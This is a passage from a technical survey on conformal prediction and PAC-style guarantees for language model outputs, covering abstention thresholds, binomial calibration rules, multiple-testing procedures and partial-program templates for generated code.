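Raising the threshold cannot lower the miss rate of nested sets, but it can raise or lower the error rate of a system that either answers or abstains. Suppose the system answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. If a stricter threshold removes 20 questions it had answered correctly, the error rate rises from 10 percent to 12.5 percent. The ratings that Khaitan and colleagues collected show the same pattern in a tiny sample. The model solved three of the nine problems it rated at 80 percent or higher, but failed on the only one it rated at 90 percent.

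A developer therefore cannot assume that a threshold stricter than an acceptable one is also acceptable. Trying many thresholds also raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Dong and Shinnou fix K thresholds in advance and test each with a failure probability of δ/K, so the chance that any bad threshold passes is at most δ. With ten thresholds, the failure probability allowed for each test is 0.5 percent, and a threshold with two errors in 65 would no longer pass. If no threshold passes, the method reports that the target is unattainable. However, their printed algorithm takes its thresholds from the calibration scores and tests each at the full δ, so their proof does not cover it.

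Kotte avoids dividing δ among thresholds by testing them in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. The scan can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ. This bound holds even if the error rate rises and falls as the thresholds loosen. However, the scan may stop early, for instance at a strict threshold where the system answers too few questions for the threshold to pass. Kotte therefore considers only thresholds at which the system answers at least 20 calibration questions.

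### The abstention floor

A system cannot reach a low error rate among its answers without abstaining often enough. Let μ be the error rate if the system answers everything, and let a be the share of inputs it answers. Suppose that at most a share ε of those answers are wrong. Answered inputs then contribute at most εa to the total error rate. The unanswered inputs contribute at most 1 − a, which happens if the model would have got every one of them wrong. Therefore

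μ ≤ εa + (1 − a)

and rearranging gives Kotte's lower limit on abstention:

1 − a ≥ (μ − ε) / (1 − ε)

With μ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the system must leave at least 0.2/0.9, or 22 percent, of inputs unanswered. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would get 700 right and 300 wrong. To keep errors within 10 percent of the answers it returns, the system can return at most 77 wrong answers along with all 700 correct ones, which leaves at least 223 questions unanswered.

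Neither more calibration data nor a better score can lower this floor. To reach it, the system needs a score that never leads it to withhold a correct answer while still returning wrong ones. The model that always reports 60 percent confidence has a floor of 33 percent, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so a system with no other score must abstain on everything to meet a 10 percent target.

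Kotte calculated the floor for several language tasks with ε = 0.1. On a standard test of finding names in news text, where the loss measures how many names a model misses or invents, the floor was 36 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 16 percent for one with 72 billion. On the factual questions with an 80 percent error rate, it was 78 percent. The quality of the score also matters, and agreement among repeated samples was the most useful score on most tasks. On two question-answering datasets, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 81 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for scores based on token probabilities.

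The floor gives developers an easy first test, since they need only a labelled sample to estimate μ. The floor does not apply to prediction sets, which can include a second or third candidate when the first is wrong, so a model with 70 percent accuracy can have prediction sets with 90 percent coverage.

Some questions have no correct answer, for instance because they rest on a false premise. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that ordinary answer confidence separated false premises from sound ones little better than chance in five models on real user questions. Wagner proposes two thresholds, one for whether the question is answerable and one for whether the answer is right, each with its own certified limit. On one benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model kept 75 percent of its correct answers with two thresholds, compared with 31 percent with a single confidence threshold.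 That benchmark is probably too easy, because a question's wording alone often reveals whether it is answerable. The limit on wrong answers was also loose, at 50 percent, because the models correctly answered only 28 to 42 percent of the answerable questions.

### Choosing between them

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, relate the choice between calibrated probabilities and prediction sets to the user's attitude to risk. They show that calibrated probabilities suit people who want the best average result over many decisions, because they can treat the probabilities as true and choose the action with the highest expected benefit. Prediction sets suit people who want a result they can count on with probability 1 − ε. These people should choose the action with the least bad worst outcome across the set.

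Suppose a doctor is choosing between two drugs for a patient who has either disease A or disease B. The first drug has a benefit of 10 if the disease is A and a harm of 50 if it is B. The second has a benefit of 5 in both cases. If a calibrated model gives A a probability of 95 percent, the first drug has an expected benefit of 7, compared with 5 for the second. If the prediction set contains both diseases, the cautious rule selects the second drug. The sets that work best with this rule depend on the benefits and harms, and Kiyani and colleagues show that these sets need not come from a threshold on a score.

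Doctors may also have information that the model lacks. Hullman and colleagues note that a probability calibrated on the model's inputs can then lead to a worse decision than the doctor's own judgement. A set gives the doctor more room to use that judgement but does not rank its members. In one image-labelling study they discuss, some participants formed their own view first and then checked whether the set contained it, while others considered only the labels in the set.

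For generated text and code, the choice between returning a set and returning a single answer depends largely on how hard the answers are to check. A programmer with a good test suite can run five candidate programs in seconds, so a set that usually contains a working one is useful. A telephone assistant has to give one answer, and the caller usually cannot check it, so the assistant should either answer or abstain. If its model is wrong on 30 percent of calls and the company will accept errors in only 10 percent of the answers given, the company needs enough staff to take at least 22 percent of the calls.

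## Setting the threshold from calibration data

The marginal rule allows nine misses among 100 calibration questions, and about 45 percent of calibration sets then give coverage below 90 percent. A developer who wants at most 5 percent of calibration sets to fall short has to allow fewer misses, which lowers the threshold and makes the prediction sets larger. The number of misses to allow can be calculated from the binomial distribution.

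### The counting rule

Park and colleagues allow the largest number of misses k for which

Σ (n choose i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(n − i), summed over i = 0, …, k, is less than δ

The sum is the probability of seeing k or fewer misses in n independent questions if the true miss rate is exactly ε. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, it takes these values:

| k | Probability of k or fewer misses |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.003% |
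| 1 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.19% |
| 3 | 0.78% |
| 4 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |

With δ = 0.05, the largest k that qualifies is 4. The developer finds the score S of the best acceptable answer to each calibration question, sorts the 100 values from lowest to highest, and sets τ to the fifth. Four questions then have S below τ and count as misses. The fifth is a success, because a prediction set includes outputs that score exactly τ. Any higher threshold would miss at least five questions, so this is the highest threshold the rule permits. (A question for which no output passes the correctness check is a miss at every threshold.)

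Split conformal prediction also puts the threshold at the fifth lowest of 100 scores if its nominal error is 5/101, or 4.95 percent. The PAC prediction set is therefore a conformal set with a stricter error target, as *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* (2022) notes. A developer can set existing conformal software to 95 percent coverage and get this threshold, which has a PAC guarantee of 90 percent coverage.

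### Proof of the rule

The developer chose the threshold because it missed four questions, so its number of misses is not a random binomial count. We therefore can't justify the threshold just by arguing that four misses would be unlikely if its true miss rate were above 10 percent. The proof by Park and colleagues instead uses a different threshold, one that does not depend on the calibration data. The proof is simplest if S has a continuous distribution, because ties then have probability zero.

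1. The miscoverage of a threshold τ is the probability that S is below τ. The sets are nested, so raising τ can only add misses, and miscoverage never falls as τ rises. Let τ* be the highest threshold with miscoverage of exactly ε. Every threshold above τ* has miscoverage greater than ε, and every other threshold meets the target.
2. Calibration therefore fails only if the threshold it selects, τ̂, is above τ*.
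3. Suppose that it is. Every calibration question that τ* misses has S below τ*, so τ̂ misses it too. Since τ̂ misses at most k calibration questions, τ* also misses at most k.
4. The value of τ* depends on the model and on the distribution of questions, but not on which questions the developer drew. The number of calibration questions that τ* misses is therefore binomial, with n trials and probability ε. The chance that it is k or less is below δ, by the choice of k. Calibration fails with at most this probability.

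In the first step, nesting puts all the bad thresholds on one side of τ*. In the third, it ensures that τ* misses no more questions than τ̂. Without nesting, bad thresholds could lie anywhere, and each would have its own chance of looking good on the calibration set.

The guarantee still holds when there are ties. If many questions share the same value of S, there may be no threshold with miscoverage of exactly ε. Vovk takes the highest threshold with miscoverage of at most ε and counts the questions whose S is at or below it. Each question has a probability of at least ε of being counted. Vovk proves that the chance of k or fewer successes in n trials falls as the probability of success rises, so the bound from step 4 still applies.

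The guarantee also covers any threshold lower than τ̂. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) includes this in its version of the theorem. A developer who decides to be more cautious after calibration can therefore lower the threshold without collecting new data.

### How many calibration questions are enough

The smallest usable calibration set is one on which the threshold may miss nothing. For this the developer needs (1 − ε)^n to be below δ. With ε = δ = 0.05, 58 questions are just too few, since 0.95^58 is 5.1 percent, but 59 are enough, since 0.95^59 is 4.8 percent. Park and colleagues give a slightly stricter condition that is easier to remember:

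n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

Halving ε roughly doubles the minimum number of calibration questions, while δ has much less effect. With ε = 0.05, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the minimum from 59 questions to 135.

With fewer questions than this, no threshold passes. For nested sets, *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) describes falling back to the set of all outputs. The guarantee then holds with any amount of data if a correct output exists, but such a set is useless for generated text.

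The next table shows how many misses the rule allows for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 as the calibration set grows. The last column uses Vovk's simpler formula, which adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the nominal error.

| Calibration questions | Misses allowed, exact binomial | As a share of n | Misses allowed, simpler formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 0 | 0% | No threshold passes |
| 50 | 1 | 2.0% | No threshold passes |
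| 100 | 4 | 4.0% | No threshold passes |
| 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 1 |
| 500 | 38 | 7.6% | 21 |
| 1,000 | 84 | 8.4% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 950 | 9.5% | 876 |

The allowed share is below the 10 percent target because the true miss rate is unknown. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, from 6 percentage points with 100 questions to 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. Going from 100 questions to 1,000 therefore makes a large difference to the sets, but going on to 10,000 makes a fairly small one.

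Vovk's simpler formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray from its expected value. The inequality has to hold for any miss rate, including 50 percent, where the number of misses varies most. At a miss rate of 10 percent, the standard deviation is only 60 percent as large, so the formula is stricter than necessary and cannot certify a 10 percent target with fewer than 150 questions. Vovk's exact version uses the binomial distribution directly. For continuous scores, it cannot be improved, because the conformal rule has the PAC guarantee if and only if the binomial condition holds. A computer can add up the binomial terms instantly, so the simpler formula is useful mainly for rough planning.

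Park and colleagues also considered a standard bound from learning theory, based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of rules is. This bound covers all thresholds at once and does not exploit the fact that bad thresholds are all on one side. The developer has to subtract

√( (ln(2n) + 1 + ln(4/δ)) / n )

from ε to get the allowed share of misses. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means more than 1,300 questions without a single miss, compared with 29 under the counting rule.

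In an ImageNet experiment with 20,000 calibration images, a target miss rate of 1 percent and δ of one in 100,000, the VC margin was about 3.5 percentage points, more than the entire target, so no threshold qualified. But the counting rule allowed about 140 misses, or 0.7 percent. Park and colleagues applied this rule to two other image classifiers with the same settings and measured miss rates of 0.66 and 0.61 percent on separate test images, about as expected.

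They also tried a method that doesn't use the count. It takes the model's probabilities as correct and adds labels, from most to least likely, until their total probability reaches 1 − ε. The resulting sets did not always meet the target. On ImageNet, after temperature scaling, they came close but were much larger than the sets from the counting rule.

### The same rule as an upper bound

The developer can equivalently ask how high the true miss rate could plausibly be, instead of whether four misses are few enough. Some people find this version of the rule easier to read. In 1934, Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson gave an upper bound, which is the miss rate at which seeing k or fewer misses would have probability δ. At any higher rate, that result would be even less likely.

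With δ = 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 8.9 percent for four misses in 100 questions and 10.2 percent for five. A developer with a 10 percent target can therefore accept four misses but not five, as before. The two versions always agree because the chance of k or fewer misses falls as the miss rate rises, so the bound is below ε exactly when that chance is below δ at a miss rate of ε.

The bound of 8.9 percent is below the 10 percent limit because misses come in whole numbers. Allowing four misses gives a failure probability of 2.4 percent, when the developer was prepared to accept 5. The developer can therefore certify coverage of 91.1 percent instead of 90 percent, with δ = 0.05.

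This works because the limit of four misses was calculated from n, ε and δ before anyone looked at the scores. Suppose the developer instead compares set sizes at many thresholds, picks the one with seven misses because its sets are small, and quotes the Clopper–Pearson bound for seven. The bound's 95 percent confidence no longer applies, because it requires the number of allowed misses to be fixed in advance.

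Vovk points out that the same calculation has long been used with ordinary test sets. If a classifier makes k errors on n held-out examples, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives an upper confidence limit on its true error rate. That bound is computed after the errors are counted, whereas in calibration the developer fixes the number of errors first and then moves the threshold until the data match it.

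### Losses other than hit or miss

So far each question has counted as a hit or a miss, but some misses are worse than others. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to a loss, a number that measures how bad it is to return a given set. In the paper's example of diagnosis from brain scans, the loss is 100 if the correct diagnosis is a stroke and the set leaves it out, but 0.1 if the correct diagnosis is "normal" and the set leaves that out. For a written report with several findings, the loss might be the share of true findings that appear nowhere in the set. The limit ε then applies to the average loss over all inputs.

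Bates and colleagues require the sets to be nested and the loss never to increase when a set gets larger. For each threshold, the developer computes an upper bound on the average loss that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer then picks the highest threshold for which the bounds at that threshold and all lower ones are below ε. The proof is the earlier one with "average loss" in place of "miss rate". If the selected threshold had an average loss above ε, the bound at τ* would have to be too low, which happens with probability at most δ.

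The bound changes because the average of many partial losses does not follow a binomial distribution. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid but loose bound. Vidmantas Bentkus showed that the chance of an unusually low average is at most e (about 2.72) times the corresponding binomial probability, so the binomial distribution is nearly the worst case. For bounded losses in general, Bates and colleagues recommend a third bound, by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, which adapts to how much the losses vary. If every input had a loss of exactly 0.08, a modest sample would be enough to estimate the average almost perfectly, but a bound that ignores variation would be no tighter than if the losses varied widely around that average. For plain hits and misses, Bates and colleagues say that the exact binomial bound should always be used.

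Bates and colleagues prove that if losses have no upper limit, a bound on the average loss that is valid for every distribution must be infinite at least 1 − δ of the time. This is because an enormous loss with a tiny probability may never show up among the calibration questions, however much it adds to the average.

### Several settings at once

Many systems for generated text have more than one adjustable number. The sampling method of Quach and colleagues has three: one for rejecting answers too similar to earlier ones, one for rejecting low-quality answers, and one for deciding when to stop sampling. There is no single direction in which all the sets grow, so no τ* separates good settings from bad ones. Even with only one number to adjust, requiring the sets to be nested can be a drawback. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, argue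 that this requirement excludes some of the best sets of programs.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, handle such cases by treating calibration as a series of hypothesis tests. The developer first writes down a finite list of settings. For three thresholds with ten values each, the list has 1,000 entries. Each setting j gets its own null hypothesis:

H_j: the miscoverage of setting j is greater than ε

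Rejecting H_j means certifying setting j. The developer runs every setting on the calibration questions, counts its misses, and converts the count into a p-value:

p_j = probability that a binomial variable with n trials and probability ε is at most the number of misses

The first table of this section gives the p-values for 100 questions and ε = 0.1. A setting with two misses has a p-value of 0.0019, and one with four has 0.024. For any u between 0 and 1, a bad setting has a p-value of u or less with probability at most u. A single setting chosen in advance therefore passes at level δ under exactly the same condition as in the counting rule.

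Xu and colleagues multiply this p-value by e, a factor that Bentkus's result requires for partial losses but not when each outcome is either a hit or a miss. Their guarantee remains valid, but the test is stricter than necessary. With 100 questions, it allows a single setting only three misses instead of four.

Testing many settings raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true miss rate just over 10 percent. Each has a 2.4 percent chance of passing with four or fewer misses. If their results were independent, there would be a 38 percent chance that at least one passed. In practice, all the settings are tested on the same questions, so their results are correlated and the chance is usually lower, but it can still be well above 5 percent. A developer who then picks the setting with the smallest sets is likely to pick one that passed by luck.

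Learn Then Test therefore limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of certifying even one setting that misses the target. If this rate is at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every certified setting meets the target. The developer can choose among them in any way, even by comparing set sizes on the same calibration questions. Tuning on calibration data normally invalidates the guarantee, but here the guarantee covers all the certified settings at once. Quach and colleagues choose the certified setting with the best combination of small sets and few wasted samples.

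If no setting passes, the method abstains, meaning it returns no rule for building sets. This can happen because the model can't meet the target or because the calibration set is too small, and the number of misses is a hint as to which. More data will almost certainly not help if the best setting misses 30 questions in 100, but it might if that setting misses only five.

A developer may also want to limit two quantities at once, such as the miss rate and the share of inputs that get an empty set. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a p-value for each limit and use the larger one. A setting is bad if it violates either limit. The p-value for the violated limit is rarely small, so the larger p-value is rarely small either, and no further correction is necessary.

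### Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing

The simplest way to control the family-wise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of N settings at level δ/N. It works however strongly the test results are correlated. Dong and Shinnou use it for their abstention thresholds.

With 20 settings and δ = 0.05, each p-value must be at most 0.0025, so the table allows a setting at most two misses. A setting with a true miss rate of 4 percent, well below the target, has only a 23 percent chance of passing, compared with 63 percent if four misses were allowed. With 1,000 settings and 100 questions, a setting must have no misses to pass, and with 10,000 settings, even one with no misses would fail. The correction matters much less with more calibration data. With 1,000 questions, a setting could pass with up to about 64 misses when 1,000 settings are tested, compared with 84 when only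 one is tested.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the settings. The developer tests the settings in a fixed order, starting with those most likely to be safe, each at the full level δ. Testing stops at the first failure, and the developer certifies every setting that passed before it. Kotte's scan of abstention thresholds is an example, and the same argument keeps the chance of certifying any bad setting to at most δ. With 20 settings and 100 questions, each setting can have up to four misses and still pass.

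Suppose there are 20 settings, and the first seven, in order, have 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 misses. Fixed-sequence testing certifies the first six and stops at the seventh. Bonferroni certifies the first four and any later ones with two misses or fewer. If the setting with six misses had come first, fixed-sequence testing would have certified nothing.

The developer must choose the order without looking at the calibration results. Sorting the settings by their calibration p-values and then testing each at the full level would be the same as applying no correction for multiple testing.

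For a single threshold with nested sets, the natural order is to test from the lowest threshold to the highest. The number of misses never falls as the threshold rises, so testing stops once there are more than four misses. Fixed-sequence testing then certifies exactly the thresholds that the counting rule would accept. This is also why the counting rule can compare many thresholds without correcting for multiple testing.

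There are procedures in between. Each has some value when the developer has a rough idea of the right order but does not trust it completely:

| Procedure for 20 settings, n = 100, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 | Misses allowed per setting | Does the order matter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonferroni | 2 | No |
| Holm–Bonferroni | 2, rising to 3 once 14 settings have passed and to 4 once 18 have | No |
| Fixed sequence with four starting points | 3 | Yes, but one early failure ends only one of the four runs |
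| Fixed sequence | 4 | Yes, and the first failure ends the test |

The Holm–Bonferroni method, one of the options that Xu and colleagues list, tests settings in order from the smallest p-value and compares each p-value with δ divided by the number of settings still untested. It never certifies fewer settings than Bonferroni, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a general scheme that gives each setting a share of δ and transfers that share to neighboring settings when the setting is certified. In an image experiment with two error limits, they repeated this kind of calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data with δ = 0.1. About 10 percent of the calibrations exceeded at least one limit, which is roughly the maximum that δ allows.

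The choice of procedure matters most when data are scarce. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared several procedures on photographs that contain many objects. The task was to list as many objects as possible while keeping the average share of wrong labels below one half. They tested 1,001 thresholds on 4,000 calibration photographs. The median list had five labels with Bonferroni and six with fixed-sequence testing.

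### Finding a good order

With three thresholds, the developer can rarely tell in advance which of 1,000 settings is safest, or which of the safe ones gives small sets. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduces Pareto testing, which splits the calibration data into two parts. On the first part, the developer measures the miss rate and average set size of every setting and discards any setting that another one beats on both. Among the remaining settings, called the Pareto frontier, smaller sets always come with more misses. The developer sorts these settings by their p-values on the first part, smallest first, and runs fixed-sequence testing on the second part. The guarantee holds because the second part had no influence on the order.

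Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues developed the method to speed up language models by skipping some layers, attention heads and input tokens, with a guaranteed limit on the loss of accuracy. Quach and colleagues use it to set their three thresholds.

Splitting the data leaves fewer questions for the final tests, but it is usually worthwhile on a large grid. With 100 questions and 1,000 settings, Bonferroni uses all the questions and allows no misses, so a setting with a true miss rate of 2 percent passes only 13 percent of the time. Pareto testing with an even split has 50 questions for the final tests and allows one miss. The same setting would pass its own test 74 percent of the time, although every setting ahead of it must also pass.

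That last condition can be hard to meet. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026), which uses Pareto testing to locate several sounds at once, notes that promising settings and a good order for testing them are difficult to find when the space of settings is large and has little structure. If the first part of the data is small, the order may be poor, and if the second part is small, the tests may be unable to certify any setting. A developer who splits 50 questions evenly has 25 for the final tests, four fewer than the minimum for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so every setting would fail even with no misses.

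## Sets written as an answer with parts left open

A threshold determines which outputs belong to a prediction set, but the set for a generated program could have millions of members, too many for a person to read. One solution is to show a single output with its uncertain parts removed. For example, the one-line database query `SELECT name FROM singer WHERE ??` represents the infinite set of queries formed by filling in the question marks. The set covers the correct answer if at least one of those queries is correct.

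The drawback of this short description is that the set must include every way of filling the gap, even absurd ones, because there is no compact way to exclude some of them.

### Partial programs

Khakhar and colleagues call such a template a "partial program" and its gaps "holes". The model first writes a complete program by greedy decoding. Software then turns the program into an abstract syntax tree, the structure a compiler or interpreter builds to process code. The root is the whole program, the nodes below it are smaller units such as statements and expressions, and the leaves are individual names and values.

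A hole must replace a node and everything below it, so the software can shorten `print([1,2,3])` to `print([??])` or `print(??)`, but not to `print([??`, which has unmatched brackets. The developer sets a maximum number of holes, m. Without this limit, the result might be `print([??,??,??])`, which is harder to read than a single hole and hardly more informative.

To decide where the holes go, the method gives each leaf v a penalty equal to its negative log probability:

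ℓ_v = −ln p(v | the nodes above v)

A leaf with probability near 1 has a penalty near zero, and a leaf with probability 0.4 has a penalty of 0.92. Opening a hole removes the penalties of the leaves inside it. The method removes as few nodes as possible to bring the total penalty of the remaining code below a limit τ. This limit is the threshold, and raising it leaves more code in place, which makes the set smaller.

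Language models predict each token from all the earlier ones, not just the nodes above it in a tree, so these penalties are only approximate. A poor approximation makes the sets larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

### A worked query

Suppose a user asks for the names of French singers, and the model writes

`SELECT name FROM singer WHERE nation = 'French'`

The correct query is `SELECT name FROM singer WHERE country = 'France'`. A simplified tree for the model's query has eight nodes: the query itself, its output list, its table list, its condition, and four leaves. The leaves have these probabilities and penalties:

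| Leaf | Probability | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `name` | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| `singer` | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| `nation` | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| `'French'` | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The total penalty is 2.17, so with a limit of 2.2 the query stays intact. With a limit of 1.3 and at most one hole, the smallest removal that works is `name`, which leaves 1.25. With a limit of 1.0, removing `name` is not enough, but removing the whole condition leaves 0.97. With a limit of 0.5, the only single hole that works is one that replaces the entire query.

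Lowering the limit from 1.3 to 1.0 moves the hole from the output list to the condition, so the sets are not nested. If the model's condition had been right and `name` had been wrong, the template for 1.3 would contain the correct query, but the template for 1.0 would not, even though it removes more code. Lowering the limit could therefore turn a success into a miss, which would invalidate the proof of the counting rule.

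Khakhar and colleagues therefore force the templates to be nested. They choose a finite list of limits in advance and find the templates for all of them together, by solving an integer program, which is an optimization problem whose variables are whole numbers. For each limit i and node v there are two variables that can be 0 or 1. β(i, v) is 1 if the template leaves out node v, and α(i, v) is 1 if v is the top of a hole. The program minimizes the sum of all the β's, subject to these constraints:

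| Constraint | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Σ_v α(i, v) ≤ m | There are at most m holes. |
| α(i, v) ≤ β(i, v) | The top of a hole is itself removed. |
| β(i, v) ≤ β(i, c) for each child c of v | Everything below a removed node goes too. |
| β(i, v) ≤ α(i, v) + β(i, parent of v) | Every removed node belongs to some hole. |
| β(i + 1, v) ≤ β(i, v) | A node removed at one limit stays removed at every lower limit. |
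| Σ_v ℓ_v · (1 − β(i, v)) ≤ τ_i | The remaining code has a total penalty within the limit. |

The limits run from lowest to highest, and the fifth constraint is the one that forces nesting. (The paper prints its indices the other way round, which contradicts the paper's own ordering of the limits.)

In the example, nesting changes the template for a limit of 1.3:

| Limit | Best template without nesting | Best templates with nesting |
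| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 | The full query (0 nodes removed) | The full query (0) |
| 1.3 | `SELECT ?? FROM singer WHERE nation = 'French'` (1) | `SELECT name FROM singer WHERE ??` (3) |
| 1.0 | `SELECT name FROM singer WHERE ??` (3) | `SELECT name FROM singer WHERE ??` (3) |
| 0.5 | `??` (8) | `??` (8) |

If the software removed `name` at the limit of 1.3, it would also have to leave `name` out at 1.0. With only one hole, it could then meet the 1.0 limit only by leaving the whole query open. Removing the condition at both limits takes fewer removals overall, 14 across the four limits instead of 17. A greedy method, which starts with the most uncertain leaf and doesn't look ahead, would remove `name` at 1.3 and then have to open the whole query at 1.0.

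Calibration then works as before. For each limit, the software checks every calibration question and counts a miss if any node left in the template is absent from the reference program. The developer selects the highest limit with no more misses than the counting rule allows.

A hole can also hold something longer than what it replaced. In an example from Khakhar and colleagues, the correct query counts American car models by joining three tables, but the generated query joins only two. The template `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM countries AS t1 JOIN ?? ON ?? WHERE t1.countryname = "usa"` still covers the correct query, because the missing join fits inside the holes.

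### Results for SQL and Python

Khakhar and colleagues tested the method on two models from 2021. PICARD translates English questions into the database language SQL, and they used 7,000 examples from Spider, a standard collection of such questions. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, had to complete Python programs from a description and some opening lines. With δ = 0.01, coverage was above the target in every case. At ε = 0.15, the templates left out this much of the code:

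| Task | Integer program | Greedy baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQL (PICARD) | about 45% of nodes | about 55% |
| Python (Codex) | about 55% of nodes | about 65% |

The number of holes made little difference, and one was usually enough. Khakhar and colleagues suggest that most errors are confined to one part of a program, though they say this needs more analysis.

The top answer alone matched the reference about 70 percent of the time for PICARD and 74 percent for Codex. Returning several top answers raised these rates only slightly, which is the paper's argument for using templates instead of lists.

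These accuracy figures also show how much better the templates could be. If a score could identify PICARD's wrong programs perfectly, then out of 100 programs the system would leave the 70 correct ones intact and replace 15 of the 30 wrong ones with a single hole each. Coverage would be 85 percent, with only about 15 percent of the nodes removed. The actual method removed three times as much. Khakhar and colleagues attribute the removals largely to errors in the underlying model, but this comparison suggests that the bigger problem is the score's failure to identify which programs contain the errors.

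### Doing without nesting

Forced nesting makes templates larger, and later work shows it is unnecessary. *Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2024) generalizes partial programs to any prediction set that a few nodes of a graph can describe. Each node stands for a group of outputs. For a three-digit number, "12?" stands for the ten numbers from 120 to 129. For a photograph, "dog" stands for all the dog breeds among the classifier's labels. An integer program finds the smallest set that reaches a required total probability with at most m nodes.

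One task uses 262 questions whose answers are years between 1970 and 2020. When asked when the building 7 Lincoln Square was completed (the correct answer is 1979), the model spread its probability over several years. An ordinary conformal set listed six of them, 1979, 1997, 2007, 2016, 2017 and 2019. With ε = 0.1 and only one interval allowed, the structured set was 1979–2019, which is 41 years. With four intervals allowed, it was 1979, 1997, 2007 and 2015–2019, which is eight years in total. With ε = 0.2, the sets were smaller, but none of them included 1979.

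These sets are not nested, since the best single interval for one probability need not lie inside the best interval for a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues get a PAC guarantee by fixed-sequence testing, starting with the setting that gives the largest sets.

Each setting may have as many misses as the counting rule allows for nested sets. The solver does not have to find the best set each time, as long as it runs the same procedure on calibration and new inputs.

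(The paper also has a marginal version, which should be used with care. Its test allows up to (n + 1)ε misses, or ten for 100 questions at ε = 0.1. This is one more than split conformal prediction allows, so average miscoverage can exceed ε.)

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a generalized form of the nested method. On the year questions, their sets were smaller in almost every setting, and much smaller with two or four intervals. Both methods had to include the same reference answer, so the comparison isolates fairly well how much nesting enlarges the sets. They report similar trends for short Python programs written by GPT-4o mini.

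### RisCoSet and the easier test of success

Comparing a template with a single reference program can count the template as wrong even when the model's program is correct. For example, the reference might use `for x in nums` where the model writes `for n in nums`. The two programs do the same thing, but the template matches the reference only if it has a hole wherever the variable appears. If only one hole is allowed, this may mean removing most of the program.

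Xu and colleagues address this with a method called RisCoSet. For each calibration task, they sample 20 additional programs from the model, run the task's tests on them, and add those that pass to the list of correct answers. A template succeeds if it contains any program on the list. They also drop the nesting constraint, solve a separate optimization problem for each limit, and use Learn Then Test to choose among the limits. The extra sampling happens only during calibration, so it does not slow down later use.

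The RisCoSet experiments used DeepSeek-Coder-33B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama-3.1-70B on three collections of Python problems: HumanEval (164 problems), MBPP (nearly 500) and the introductory part of APPS (1,000). Each of 100 random splits used half of a collection for calibration and half for testing, with δ = 0.1. Average coverage was above the target throughout. At ε = 0.15, RisCoSet removed 24.5 percent fewer nodes on MBPP and 20.3 percent fewer on APPS than the better of the two earlier methods, the nested integer program and its greedy variant.

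Xu and colleagues changed the test of success and the nesting rule at the same time. They did not run the nested method with the longer list of correct answers, so their results don't show exactly how much of this gain comes from the easier test. They did vary the number of extra samples on MBPP. With only one, which is close to the old test, the templates lost noticeably more code. Five samples gave most of the improvement, and increasing the number to 80 added little. The longer list therefore accounts for a substantial part of the gain. Dropping the nesting rule probably accounts for some of it too, given what Zhang and colleagues found with the test of success held fixed. Xu and colleagues do not compare RisCoSet with Zhang and colleagues' method, which had already removed nesting from partial programs.

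The easier test is still better for most purposes, because a programmer wants code that works and has no reason to prefer the reference solution. Its remaining errors are mostly conservative, since a template counts as a miss if the only correct programs it contains were never sampled. But part of the 24.5 percent gain comes from changing what counts as success rather than from placing the holes better.

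RisCoSet's p-value includes a factor of e that the proof by Xu and colleagues doesn't need and that Quach and colleagues leave out. With 250 calibration problems, ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, the factor lowers the number of misses allowed for a single setting from 29 to 27, so RisCoSet removes slightly more code from the templates than it needs to.

RisCoSet still removes a large amount of code. On MBPP with ε = 0.1, the templates lost an average of 82.3 percent of their nodes with fixed-sequence testing and 87.9 percent with the Bonferroni correction. Allowing more than one hole made this worse. All three models are at least two years old, and current models would probably do better on these problems. Even so, a short program that has lost four-fifths of its nodes may have little left beyond the function's name and arguments.

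### Removing claims from text

Text has no syntax tree that marks off its facts, but the same idea applies. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, treat a text y as a description of the set of all statements that imply it:

E(y) = {y′ : y′ implies y}

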